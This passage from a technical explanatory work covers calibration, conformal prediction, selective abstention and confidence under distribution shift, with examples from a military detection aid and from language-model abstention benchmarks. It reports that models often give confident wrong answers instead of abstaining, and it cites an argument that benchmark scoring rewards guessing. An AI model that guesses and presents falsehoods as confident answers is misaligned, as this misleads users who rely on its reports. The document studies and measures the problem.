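Dawid therefore starts instead with forecasts for individual cases and asks which group frequencies they should match. Matching only the overall average is too weak a test. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always gives 0% or 100% and is always right. On the odd-numbered days alone, the first forecaster is miscalibrated, because it rained on all of them or none of them. Dawid's strictest test covers every group identifiable from the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. For an aid whose information includes the sensor, the new-sensor cases are one of these groups, and Aid B fails the test.

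This test is so strict that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass, their forecasts must converge as the cases accumulate. The forecasts they converge on are the nearest thing in Dawid's paper to a correct probability for an individual, but the result has two serious limits. The forecasts converge only in the long run, so a forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of cases and still pass. There is also no general method for producing forecasts that are sure to pass however events turn out.

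The probabilities it picks out also depend on the information used. A forecaster who knows more will give different numbers, and the less informed forecaster's numbers will be averages of them. Aid B's 98%, for example, is the average of 760 cases at 100% and 40 at 60%. Someone who knows only the score can reasonably use that figure, but it is a bad one for someone who also knows the sensor. Dawid goes further and denies that objective individual risks exist, so in his view there is no true number for a better score to reveal.

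Dawid thinks other people can still reasonably have some limited confidence in such a forecast if the forecaster's earlier numbers have held up in many tests on suitable groups. But using more detail makes forecasts harder to validate, so he thinks it may often be worth restricting them to a few characteristics for which there is plenty of data. For a decision aid, that would mean choosing the characteristics that matter most, and the sensor would be an obvious candidate.

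### Calibrating within many groups

A developer can also try to calibrate the scores within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned with fairness, particularly with lenders who give every member of a disadvantaged community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly calibrated for the community, but it doesn't show which members would repay.

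Their definition starts from a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. Roughly, a set of scores is multicalibrated if, for every group in the collection and every score *v*, the members of the group with that score have an average probability within α of *v*. The collection can include any group that a simple computation can pick out from the recorded data, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes.

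The algorithm achieves this by searching for a group and a score where the outcomes differ from the score by more than the tolerance, moving those scores to the observed frequency, and repeating until it finds no more. For Aid B, if the collection of groups includes "new sensor", it would find the 40 cases and lower their scores from 98% to 60%. With a tight enough tolerance, it would also raise the scores of the 760 cases from the old sensors to 100%. A user who checked every case scored at 60% or below would then check 240 cases and catch all 100 errors. The Brier score would fall to about 0.058, and AUROC would rise to about 0.92.

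AUROC rises because this kind of correction, unlike temperature scaling, uses information about the case besides its score, so it can rank some cases scored at 98% below others with the same score. The correction also does little harm to accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibrating an existing model's scores adds almost nothing to its average squared error, and that large changes to the scores reduce that error.

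The main limit is the amount of data. The guarantee covers only groups above a chosen minimum size, and covering every possible subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which no small sample can support. The paper's bound on the number of labelled cases needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Even the 40 cases in the example are not many, since a sensor that is right on 24 of them could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

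Computing time is another limit. The basic algorithm may have to check every group in the collection, and the researchers show that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no algorithm can avoid a long search in general. The algorithm also can't find a group that can't be identified from the data. If nobody recorded which sensor took each image, and this can't be inferred from the rest of the data, the algorithm will leave the 40 cases at 98%.

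### Sets of answers with a guaranteed success rate

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of attaching a probability to one answer, it gives a set of answers and guarantees how often such sets will contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure for a classifier that gives every label a probability. To be right 90% of the time, a developer would proceed as follows:

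1. Set aside, say, 500 labelled cases that the classifier has never seen.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. The result is large when the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Put the 500 results in order and take the 451st smallest as the threshold. (The rank is 90% of 501, rounded up.)
4. For a new case, include every label whose probability is at least 1 minus the threshold.

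If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of 15% or more. An image that the classifier rates as 70% truck, 20% missile launcher and 10% bus would get the set "truck or missile launcher". A longer set indicates more doubt and also shows the operator the alternatives, which a score of 70% does not.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 500, its result is equally likely to fall at any of the 501 places in the combined order. The set contains the right label whenever the result falls within the first 451 places, which has a probability of 451/501, or slightly over 90%. This holds for any classifier and requires no assumption about what the data looks like, but a bad classifier makes the sets too long or too arbitrary to be useful. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000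 calibration cases, a particular developer's success rate will usually be between 88% and 92%.

Researchers call this success rate "coverage", which is different from the share of cases that an aid answers. Coverage has the same weakness as Aid B's 98%. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, the method still achieves its guaranteed 90% coverage.

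For predictions of a quantity, such as a temperature or a price, the most common version of the method puts a band of the same width around every prediction. Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, shows that such bands contain the true value too often on easy inputs and too rarely on hard ones. Cotton also calculates the loss in average log-probability when someone turns the method into a full probability forecast, compared with a forecaster who knows how the errors vary from input to input. The loss is exactly the mutual information between the error and the input, meaning how much the input reveals about the likely error, and no adjustment that ignores the input can reduce it. The remedy is to estimate the uncertainty for each input and set the band's width to match. Cotton does not reject the guarantee, and considers the method often ideal when the user needs the set itself, as in drawing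 up a shortlist.

### Why no method can guarantee every case

A user would like a 90% guarantee for the case at hand, whatever its features. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why that is unattainable. In their example, a doctor tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. A guarantee of 95% on average would allow such statements to be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older ones.

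Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that when inputs vary continuously, a method cannot guarantee 95% coverage for practically every individual input, whatever the data is like, unless its ranges have infinite average length. No earlier case matches the new one exactly. If nothing is known about how outcomes at this exact input relate to outcomes at similar ones, the earlier cases can't be used to narrow the range, and the only safe range includes every possible outcome.

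Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve. They required 95% success in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without specifying the groups in advance. A crude way to do this is to demand 99.5% success overall. Even if all the failures, at most 0.5% of cases, fell within a single group of 10%, that group's failure rate would be only 5%. But this makes the ranges much wider, and the researchers proved that no method can do substantially better. For groups of at least 1%, the overall success rate would have to be 99.95%.

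These theorems apply only to methods that must work for any data, so developers can avoid them by making assumptions about the data. If similar inputs have similar outcomes, earlier cases carry information about a new one, and with enough data the ranges can come close to the desired rate for each input. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists several compromises that researchers have pursued since, including a method that gives approximate guarantees if the data follows a particular kind of mixture. But the user then depends on the assumption, which can fail. For example, a network may process two images almost identically even though they come from sensors with very different error rates.

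The other solution is to define the groups in advance. A developer can run the conformal procedure separately for each sensor, so that each has its own threshold and 90% guarantee. This works as long as the groups are few and simple compared with the amount of data. At the 90% level, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases has no usable threshold, so the method has to include every label.

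When a detection from the new sensor scores 98%, the operator needs to know which groups the developer checked. A display could add that the image came from the new sensor and that only 24 of 40 such detections with this score were right. That would warn her in a way the 98% alone did not, but it would also be a partial explanation, like the date of the database record in the depot example.

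## Declining to answer when confidence is low

An aid can abstain whenever its score is below a threshold, instead of showing every score and leaving the operator to decide what to do. Researchers call this selective prediction and measure it by coverage (the share of cases answered) and the error rate among the answered cases. Aid B scored 800 recommendations at 98% and 200 at 58%. If it answers every case, its coverage is 100% and its error rate is 10%. If it answers only the 800 cases scored at 98%, its coverage falls to 80% and its error rate to 2%.

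When a model can decline to answer, its accuracy on the questions it answers and its coverage, the share of questions it answers, mean little without each other. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Of all questions, the first model answers only 0.05% wrongly and fewer than 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. The second model might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so researchers have to compare the models' error rates at the same coverage to find out which is better at abstaining.

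### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs *L* and a referral costs *R*. If the aid has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Answering is therefore cheaper than referring when

(1 − *p*)*L* < *R*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *R*/*L*.

Under Chow's rule, an aid answers only when its chance of being right is above a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than referring the case to a person. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer in 1970. If an error is 20 times as bad as a referral, the aid should answer only when its chance of being right is above 95%. If an error is only twice as bad, the threshold drops to 50%.

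Suppose an error carries a penalty of 20 and a referral a penalty of 1. Under Chow's rule, an aid should then answer only when its confidence is at least 95%. Aid B should answer the 800 cases it scores at 98% and refer the other 200. The 16 errors among the 800 add 320 and the referrals add 200, for a total penalty of 520, compared with 2,000 for answering every case and 1,000 for referring every case. Aid A scores every case at 90%, so it would refer all 1,000 and would not reduce anyone's workload.

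The rule treats the score as a true probability. If Aid B were right on only 80% of the 800 cases scored at 98%, it would still answer all of them and get 160 wrong.

| Policy | Cost if the 98% score is accurate | Cost if those cases are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 2,000 | 4,880 |
| Answer above 95%, refer the rest | 520 | 3,400 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |

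In the second column, following the rule costs more than three times as much as not using the aid. Checking the lowest-scored cases first requires only that the scores rank cases correctly, but a cut-off at 95% also requires the scores themselves to be accurate.

The rule also assumes that a referral has a fixed cost, but reviewers can make mistakes too. If they get a share *h* of the referred cases wrong, each referral costs *R* + *hL*, and the threshold becomes 1 − *R*/*L* − *h*. If reviewers are wrong on 5% of referrals, for example, a confidence threshold of 95% falls to 90%. A developer would need to measure *h* on referred cases, because these are likely to be harder than average for people as well.

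### Setting the threshold on labelled cases

Developers can test the scores by running the aid on labelled cases and looking for a threshold at which the error rate among the cases it answers is acceptable. But the error rate in a limited sample may be low by chance, and a developer who tries many thresholds is likely to find one that looks better than it is.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to allow for this luck. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% probability, while the network answered for almost 60% of the images. (They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.)

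A recent version for language models comes from Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. The developer chooses a target error rate and an acceptable risk, δ, of missing it, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Fix a list of *K* possible thresholds before looking at any results.
2. Run the model on the labelled cases. For each threshold, count the cases it would answer, *n*, and the errors among them, *e*.
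3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold, with at most a δ/*K* chance that the bound is too low.
4. Choose the threshold that answers the most cases while its upper bound stays at or below the target. If there is none, the target is unattainable with this model and this score.

Dividing δ by *K* keeps the chance that any of the bounds is too low at or below δ. The simplest bound is

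*e*/*n* + √(ln(*K*/δ) / 2*n*),

and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution often gives a tighter one.

A developer of Aid B might want at most 5% errors among answered cases and accept a 5% risk of missing that target. The developer might consider two thresholds, one that lets every case through and one that admits only cases scored at 98%. On 1,000 labelled cases, the second threshold gives 16 errors in 800 answers. The upper bound on the error rate is 6.8% by the simple formula, which is too high, but about 3.2% by the exact calculation, so the threshold qualifies. With only 100 labelled cases and 2 errors in 80 answers, even the exact bound is about 8.7%, and the developer would have to conclude that the target was unattainable. An aid that made no errors would still need at least 72 answered cases to qualify.

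Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven language models and report that the error rate among answered questions stayed within the chosen limits. Their proof depends on fixing the thresholds in advance and dividing δ by the number of thresholds. Their published algorithm does neither, so a developer who copied it exactly would not have the guarantee they proved.

The proof also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones and that nobody changes the model. The first assumption could fail for Aid B. All 16 of its errors at 98% came from the new sensor, where it was right only 60% of the time. If that sensor later supplied 400 of the 800 high-scoring cases, and the aid was still right on 60% of them, 160 answers would be wrong. The second column of the table shows this result, which requires no change to the aid's model or threshold.

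Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, saw a threshold fail on questions from a new collection. They gave short factual questions to Qwen3-14B, an open model, and trained a separate selector to judge whether each answer was right. They calibrated the selector on questions from the TriviaQA collection and used thresholds of 65% and 85%. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector answered more often than a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of its answers were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). On questions from another collection, NQ-Open, the selector still beat the filter, but it made so many mistakes that a system that never answered would have scored higher. The automatic grading could mark a correct answer as wrong because of its wording, though a partial human check supported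 the TriviaQA result.

### How often language models decline

A chat model usually has no separate threshold. It abstains by writing that it does not know, and it may do so too rarely. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this, designed for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, each with a short, exact answer. The models get no search tools. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

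The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted),

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. This is easy to confuse with the error rate among answered questions. A model that answers 99 questions out of 100 correctly and the last one incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 1% of its answers are wrong.

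In November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, and the best scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth, with a score of zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Models have improved since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that were too easy for the models, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

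The most accurate model in that list is Claude Fable 5.1, with 68%, but it is far from the best at abstaining. Its accuracy and index together imply that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon gives an accuracy of about 59%, with fewer than 5% of the questions answered incorrectly. Of the answers each model gave, leaving aside partially correct ones, roughly 7% of Gemini's were wrong, against 24% of Claude's. Fable 5.1 was also no more cautious than its slightly less accurate predecessor, Fable 5. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both on the previous version of the questions, Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), and the two had the same index.

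Claude answered many more questions than Gemini, so these figures don't show which model better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude's error rate might have been much lower if it had withheld its least confident answers until its coverage matched Gemini's. But for a user who won't filter the answers further, Gemini's were clearly safer to trust.

Even the model with the highest index score would not be good enough for a user for whom a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a referral. The index adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever a model is more than 50% confident. If each referral counts as a loss of 1 and each wrong answer as a loss of 20, Gemini 4 Carbon's results would give a total loss of about 1,300 per 1,000 questions and Claude Fable 5.1's about 4,500, compared with 1,000 for referring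 every question. The questions were deliberately hard, and the models might have declined more often if the instructions had stated the penalty for a mistake.

All of these questions have answers, but *AbstentionBench* (2025) also includes questions that nobody should answer as asked, because they lack necessary information, rest on a false premise or concern something unknown. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Those models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to today's models, but the result is still a reason to test abstention separately each time a developer improves a model's reasoning.

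### Why models guess, and how to train them not to

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a major reason why models keep producing confident falsehoods, since developers choose and train models to do well on such tests.

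Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 95% the penalty is 19 points. This is Chow's rule again with the costs from Aid B, because a right answer saves the 1 that a referral would have cost, and a wrong answer costs 19 more than a referral. A model can get the best score only if it knows its own chance of being right, and the rule gives it a reason to be honest without supplying that knowledge.

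Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used tests to adopt such penalties, because adding a few specialised tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place. Artificial Analysis has partly done this. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its overall ranking now includes results from AA-Omniscience, with accuracy counting for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%.

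Developers can apply the same idea in training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for solving a problem, 0 for an error and an intermediate amount, *c*, for falling back on a safe alternative such as "I don't know". Trying to solve the problem then gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of success is above *c*. Standard training methods worked badly with this reward. In a maze task, a small network with a fallback reward of 0.3 or more soon learned to fall back every time, while with a reward of 0.1 it moved towards never falling back. Once a model does the same thing nearly every time, it gets too few examples of the alternatives to learn from, so the researchers changed the training objective to keep success from becoming too rare.

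In one study, the most cautious setting cut a model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and reduced its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. However, the answers it still gave were unreliable. A model with a 79.1% error rate can have solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious version solved at most 17.8%. At least a third of its answers were therefore wrong, although the reward of 0.8 for falling back instead of answering made an attempt worthwhile only above 80% confidence.

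Training a model to abstain can appear to teach it more about abstention than it does. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain, with filtering the original model's answers by confidence. They adjusted the filter so that both approaches answered the same share of questions. Any remaining difference in error rate could then come from the trained model giving better answers or from it being better at choosing which answers to withhold.

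The tests covered three open models and three collections of factual questions. Of the questions TruthRL's models declined, the original models had answered 84.3% incorrectly. A simple filter based on the probabilities of the words in each answer did much worse, at 59.5%. A filter that asked the model the same question several times and checked whether the answers agreed in meaning reached 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from better answers.

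The researchers therefore trained the models only to be accurate and added a filter afterwards. When the filter estimated correctness from the model's internal activity, this approach had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. A bigger practical advantage is that users can adjust the filter's threshold. Retraining with TruthRL under different rewards for abstaining changed coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings, so a developer could not easily use it to produce separate versions for cautious and bold users. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and larger models may behave differently.

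### What abstention costs

When a model declines to answer, someone else has to handle the problem. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that stops a language model partway through a solution once its estimated chance of success falls below the value of abstaining. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, one model was right 43% of the time when it attempted everything. With the new method, it abandoned 90% of the problems and was right on 91% of those it finished, compared with 75% for the best alternative. Out of 1,000 problems, people would have received 900, including about 340 that the model would have solved.

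When there are too few people to handle referrals, the cost of each referral also rises with the number of referrals. If Aid B's users could handle only 100 of its 200 referrals, the aid would have to answer the other 100 cases with a 58% chance of being right. Those cases would add 42 errors, and the total cost would rise from 520 to 1,260. Lowering coverage further would not help, because users could not handle the extra referrals. Too little abstention also creates work. Arora and colleagues point out that when a model guesses, its users have to check everything it produces.

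The benefits of abstention may also be uneven across groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones and colleagues (2021) studied five image and text datasets. They found that abstention could raise overall accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and that accuracy in some groups fell as the aid abstained more. This can happen when an aid relies on a misleading cue that makes it confidently wrong about one group. Suppose an aid gets 60 of 100 cases from such a group right. If 50 cases pass the confidence threshold and only 20 of those are right, accuracy among answered cases falls from 60% to 40%. In the same study, training models to be about equally accurate for every group before adding a threshold was a partial remedy, because abstention then improved accuracy in every group.

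A refusal without an explanation, like a low score without one, leaves the user not knowing why the aid is unsure, so she can't tell what to do next. She should change the question if it rests on a false premise, but ask someone else if the aid merely lacks knowledge.

Finally, users may take an answer as a sign that the case is safe. Aid B's 16 remaining errors are spread among 800 answers, and if the display shows no scores, a recommendation that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one that passed easily. Suppose an officer who checks every case catches half of the aid's errors. Suppose also that she stops checking the answered cases once the aid begins to refer doubtful ones, and that people decide all the referred cases correctly. If the scores are accurate, the number of errors she misses still falls from 50 to 16. If the aid is right in only 80% of the cases it scores at 98%,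 the number rises from 122 to 160.

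## Confidence in changed conditions and on unfamiliar inputs

Calibration describes a model and a population of cases together, so a change in the cases can ruin it while the model stays the same. Aid B's 98% score was accurate only because the new sensor supplied no more than 40 of the 800 cases that received it. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, build the population into their definition of a network's true confidence. For a label *k*, it is

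P(*k* is the right label | the network's output for *k*),

a probability that holds for one particular population of cases. In another population, the same output from the same network can have a different chance of being right, and so needs a different score.

### How a change in the cases breaks calibration

The simplest change is in how common each answer is. Suppose an aid decides whether a vehicle is a missile launcher or a truck, and its developer calibrated it on images of which half showed launchers. In the field, both kinds of vehicle look just as they did in the test, but only one in ten is a launcher. If π was the old share of launchers and π′ is the new one, the correct odds that a vehicle is a launcher are

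old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these by 1/9 gives even odds, so the real chance is now 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through a similar case and describes a general pattern of calibration worsening faster than accuracy. It also cites Li and Yang's finding that as few as 50 labelled cases from the new conditions can restore most of the lost calibration.

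Fifty cases would be enough to expose a failure as large as the one in the Air Force test. If an aid's scores average 90% and only 13 of 50 checked outputs are right, its accuracy in those conditions is probably between 16% and 40%. But someone has to suspect that the conditions have changed, and then determine the right answers to those 50 cases.

Often the change is in the mix of inputs, for example when more images come from the new sensor. A score would stay calibrated after such a change if it equalled the chance of being right given everything about the image, including its sensor. Aid B's original score did not account for the sensor, but its multicalibrated version would stay calibrated whatever share of the images came from each sensor.

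The link between the image and the right answer can change too. If an army starts carrying its launchers on a civilian make of truck, images like those that used to show harmless vehicles will often show launchers, and a fixed method of scoring confidence from the image alone cannot stay accurate.

Developers can correct only for changes that appear in their data. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide a shift into observable and unobservable parts, and argue that established corrections for language models address only the observable part. They instead calculate how badly a model could perform if the unobserved factors had a given strength. Developers must still judge how strong those factors might be, unless they can estimate it from labelled cases from the new conditions.

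### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of confidence scores under distribution shift. They tested an ordinary network's top probability before and after temperature scaling. They also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and averages the results of many runs, and ensembles, which average the predictions of ten networks that start from different random settings. The comparison included several forms of variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each of a network's weights.

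The main tests used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet. Sixteen kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, each applied at five strengths, gave 80 distorted versions of each test set. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low on ordinary test images and under slight distortion, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortion grew. The table gives the median ECE across the distorted versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

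| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still improved calibration on these photographs, but it worsened calibration on a collection of online advertisements, where the researchers simulated change by replacing some of the recorded categories with random ones. The median ECE was 11.3% with temperature scaling and 9.7% without it. Ensembles didn't improve ECE either (10.0%), although they had the best Brier scores at most levels of change. The Brier scores worsened mostly because calibration got worse, not because the models got worse at separating likely from unlikely clicks, so recalibrating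 on fresh data could have repaired much of the damage.

Ensembles help because separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose each of five networks gives 95% to its preferred label and 5% to the other. On a familiar image, all five choose "launcher" and the average is 95%. On an unfamiliar one, three choose "launcher" and two choose "truck", so the average for "launcher" drops to 59%. The method fails if all five have learned the same misleading cue, because they will then agree on the wrong answer. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, with five times the computation of a single network. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under heavy distortion, so the benefit did not come simply from size.

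The researchers also tested inputs that, unlike a distorted photograph of a dog, had no right answer among the model's categories. When networks trained only on digits were shown images of letters, most methods gave high confidence scores. For text classifiers trained to sort posts from ten newsgroups, only ensembles consistently gave lower confidence scores to posts from ten other newsgroups. In the hardest test, classifiers trained on DNA sequences from ten groups of bacteria received a mixture of sequences from those ten and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the outputs with confidence scores of 90% or more were correct.

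Good results on ordinary test data did not usually predict good results after a shift. On the handwritten digits, one form of variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test, so a buyer who chose by that test would have rejected it. But it had the best Brier score, by a wide margin, once the digits were heavily rotated or moved.

### How far newer methods close the gap

Salvador and colleagues recalibrate a network on deliberately distorted images. They make several copies of the calibration set, apply one kind of distortion at increasing strength, and find the best temperature for each copy. When unlabelled images arrive from the field, they calculate the network's average top probability on them and use the temperature of the distorted copy with the closest average. In one of their examples, the calibration error was lowest when the two averages were closest, even though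 the field images had a different kind of distortion from the copies. A simpler version, which fits one temperature to all the copies together, worked about as well and needs no field images.

The matching version relies on the average score falling when accuracy falls. If the Air Force program's scores averaged 90% on the second sensor's images, the method would have matched those images with clean or lightly spoiled ones and changed the scores little.

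Researchers have since tested language models in a similar way. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from becoming overconfident late in training. Their method keeps a copy of the model from early in training, when its calibration is best, and penalises the final model for moving too far from that copy's predictions. They trained Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested it on that set and three others.

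| Tested on | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, Xie and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (same set as in training) | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| SciQ | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.3% | 9.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4% | 12.5% |

The new method removed about half of the error on the two hardest sets, but the remaining error was still more than five times the error on ARC-Easy. Moving to SciQ did almost no harm under either kind of training, so a new set of questions is not always a serious shift.

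The ordinary model's calibration error on ARC-Challenge had little to do with the shift from ARC-Easy. Its ECE was 18.3% when Xie and colleagues trained it on ARC-Easy, and still 17.2% when they trained it on ARC-Challenge itself. With their own method, the ECE was 9.3% after training on ARC-Easy and 3.6% after training on ARC-Challenge. The method was thus better at reducing general overconfidence than at undoing the effect of new questions.

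Two other studies also report partial success. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to estimate their confidence before and after reasoning. Calibration also improved on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on TriviaQA. However, the paper treats a third set, SimpleQA, as a more extreme shift and describes calibration on new kinds of question as still challenging. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated a method in one group of languages and tested it on mathematics problems in another. Its average ECE was 0.08, against 0.14 for the models' token probabilities.

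One variant in that study had a good ECE in ordinary tests, but when the researchers moved it between collections of mathematics problems, it did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities. This matches the 2019 finding that an ordinary test is a poor way to choose a method for changed conditions. The researchers also note that the method's statistical guarantee no longer holds after such a shift. Llama3-8B and the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models in *CALIBER* are much smaller than today's leading systems, whose errors may differ in size.

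### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

The structure of many image networks makes them most confident about some of the strangest possible inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. These units divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, no unit switches between these two behaviours, so the raw value for every label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

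The proof follows what happens when someone multiplies an input by a larger and larger number, *a*:

1. The scaled inputs lie on a straight line leading away from zero. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
2. In that last region, the raw value of each label changes at a constant rate as *a* grows.
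3. Unless two labels have identical weights in that region, one label has the highest rate for almost any starting input.
4. The lead of that label over every other grows without limit, and its probability approaches 100%.

Suppose the labels are "launcher" and "truck", and that along one such line the raw value of "launcher" exceeds that of "truck" by 0.5*a* − 1. The confidence in the label with the higher value is 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the size of the gap between the two values. The last column shows the same scores with a temperature of 2.

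| *a* | Lead of "launcher" | Output | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | Truck | 62% | 56% |
| 2 | 0 | Tie | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | Launcher | 98% | 88% |
| 20 | 9 | Launcher | 99.99% | 98.9% |

If the original image (*a* = 1) resembles the training data, the network's low confidence is appropriate. At *a* = 20, every pixel is 20 times as bright and the input resembles nothing in the training data, but the network's confidence is close to 100%.

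Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because the lead still grows after it is divided by a constant. At a temperature of 2, confidence reaches 99.99% at *a* = 38 instead of 20. An aid with a reject option that refers every case below 95% confidence to a person would refer the more familiar inputs on this line, up to about *a* = 7.9, and answer all the stranger ones beyond. Adding a "none of the above" label does not help either if the network computes its raw value in the usual way, since another label may still have the highest rate.

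Hein and colleagues checked the theorem by multiplying images of random noise until a network gave them 99.9% confidence. The typical multiplier was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

The theorem applies only to inputs without an upper limit. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so no camera can produce the image at *a* = 20, and the researchers accept that their theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore forced the multiplied noise back into the permitted range. The ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7% of these images a confidence above 95%. But this experiment tested only noise, and the theorem does not cover moderate changes such as a steeper viewing angle, so it does not explain the Air Force result.

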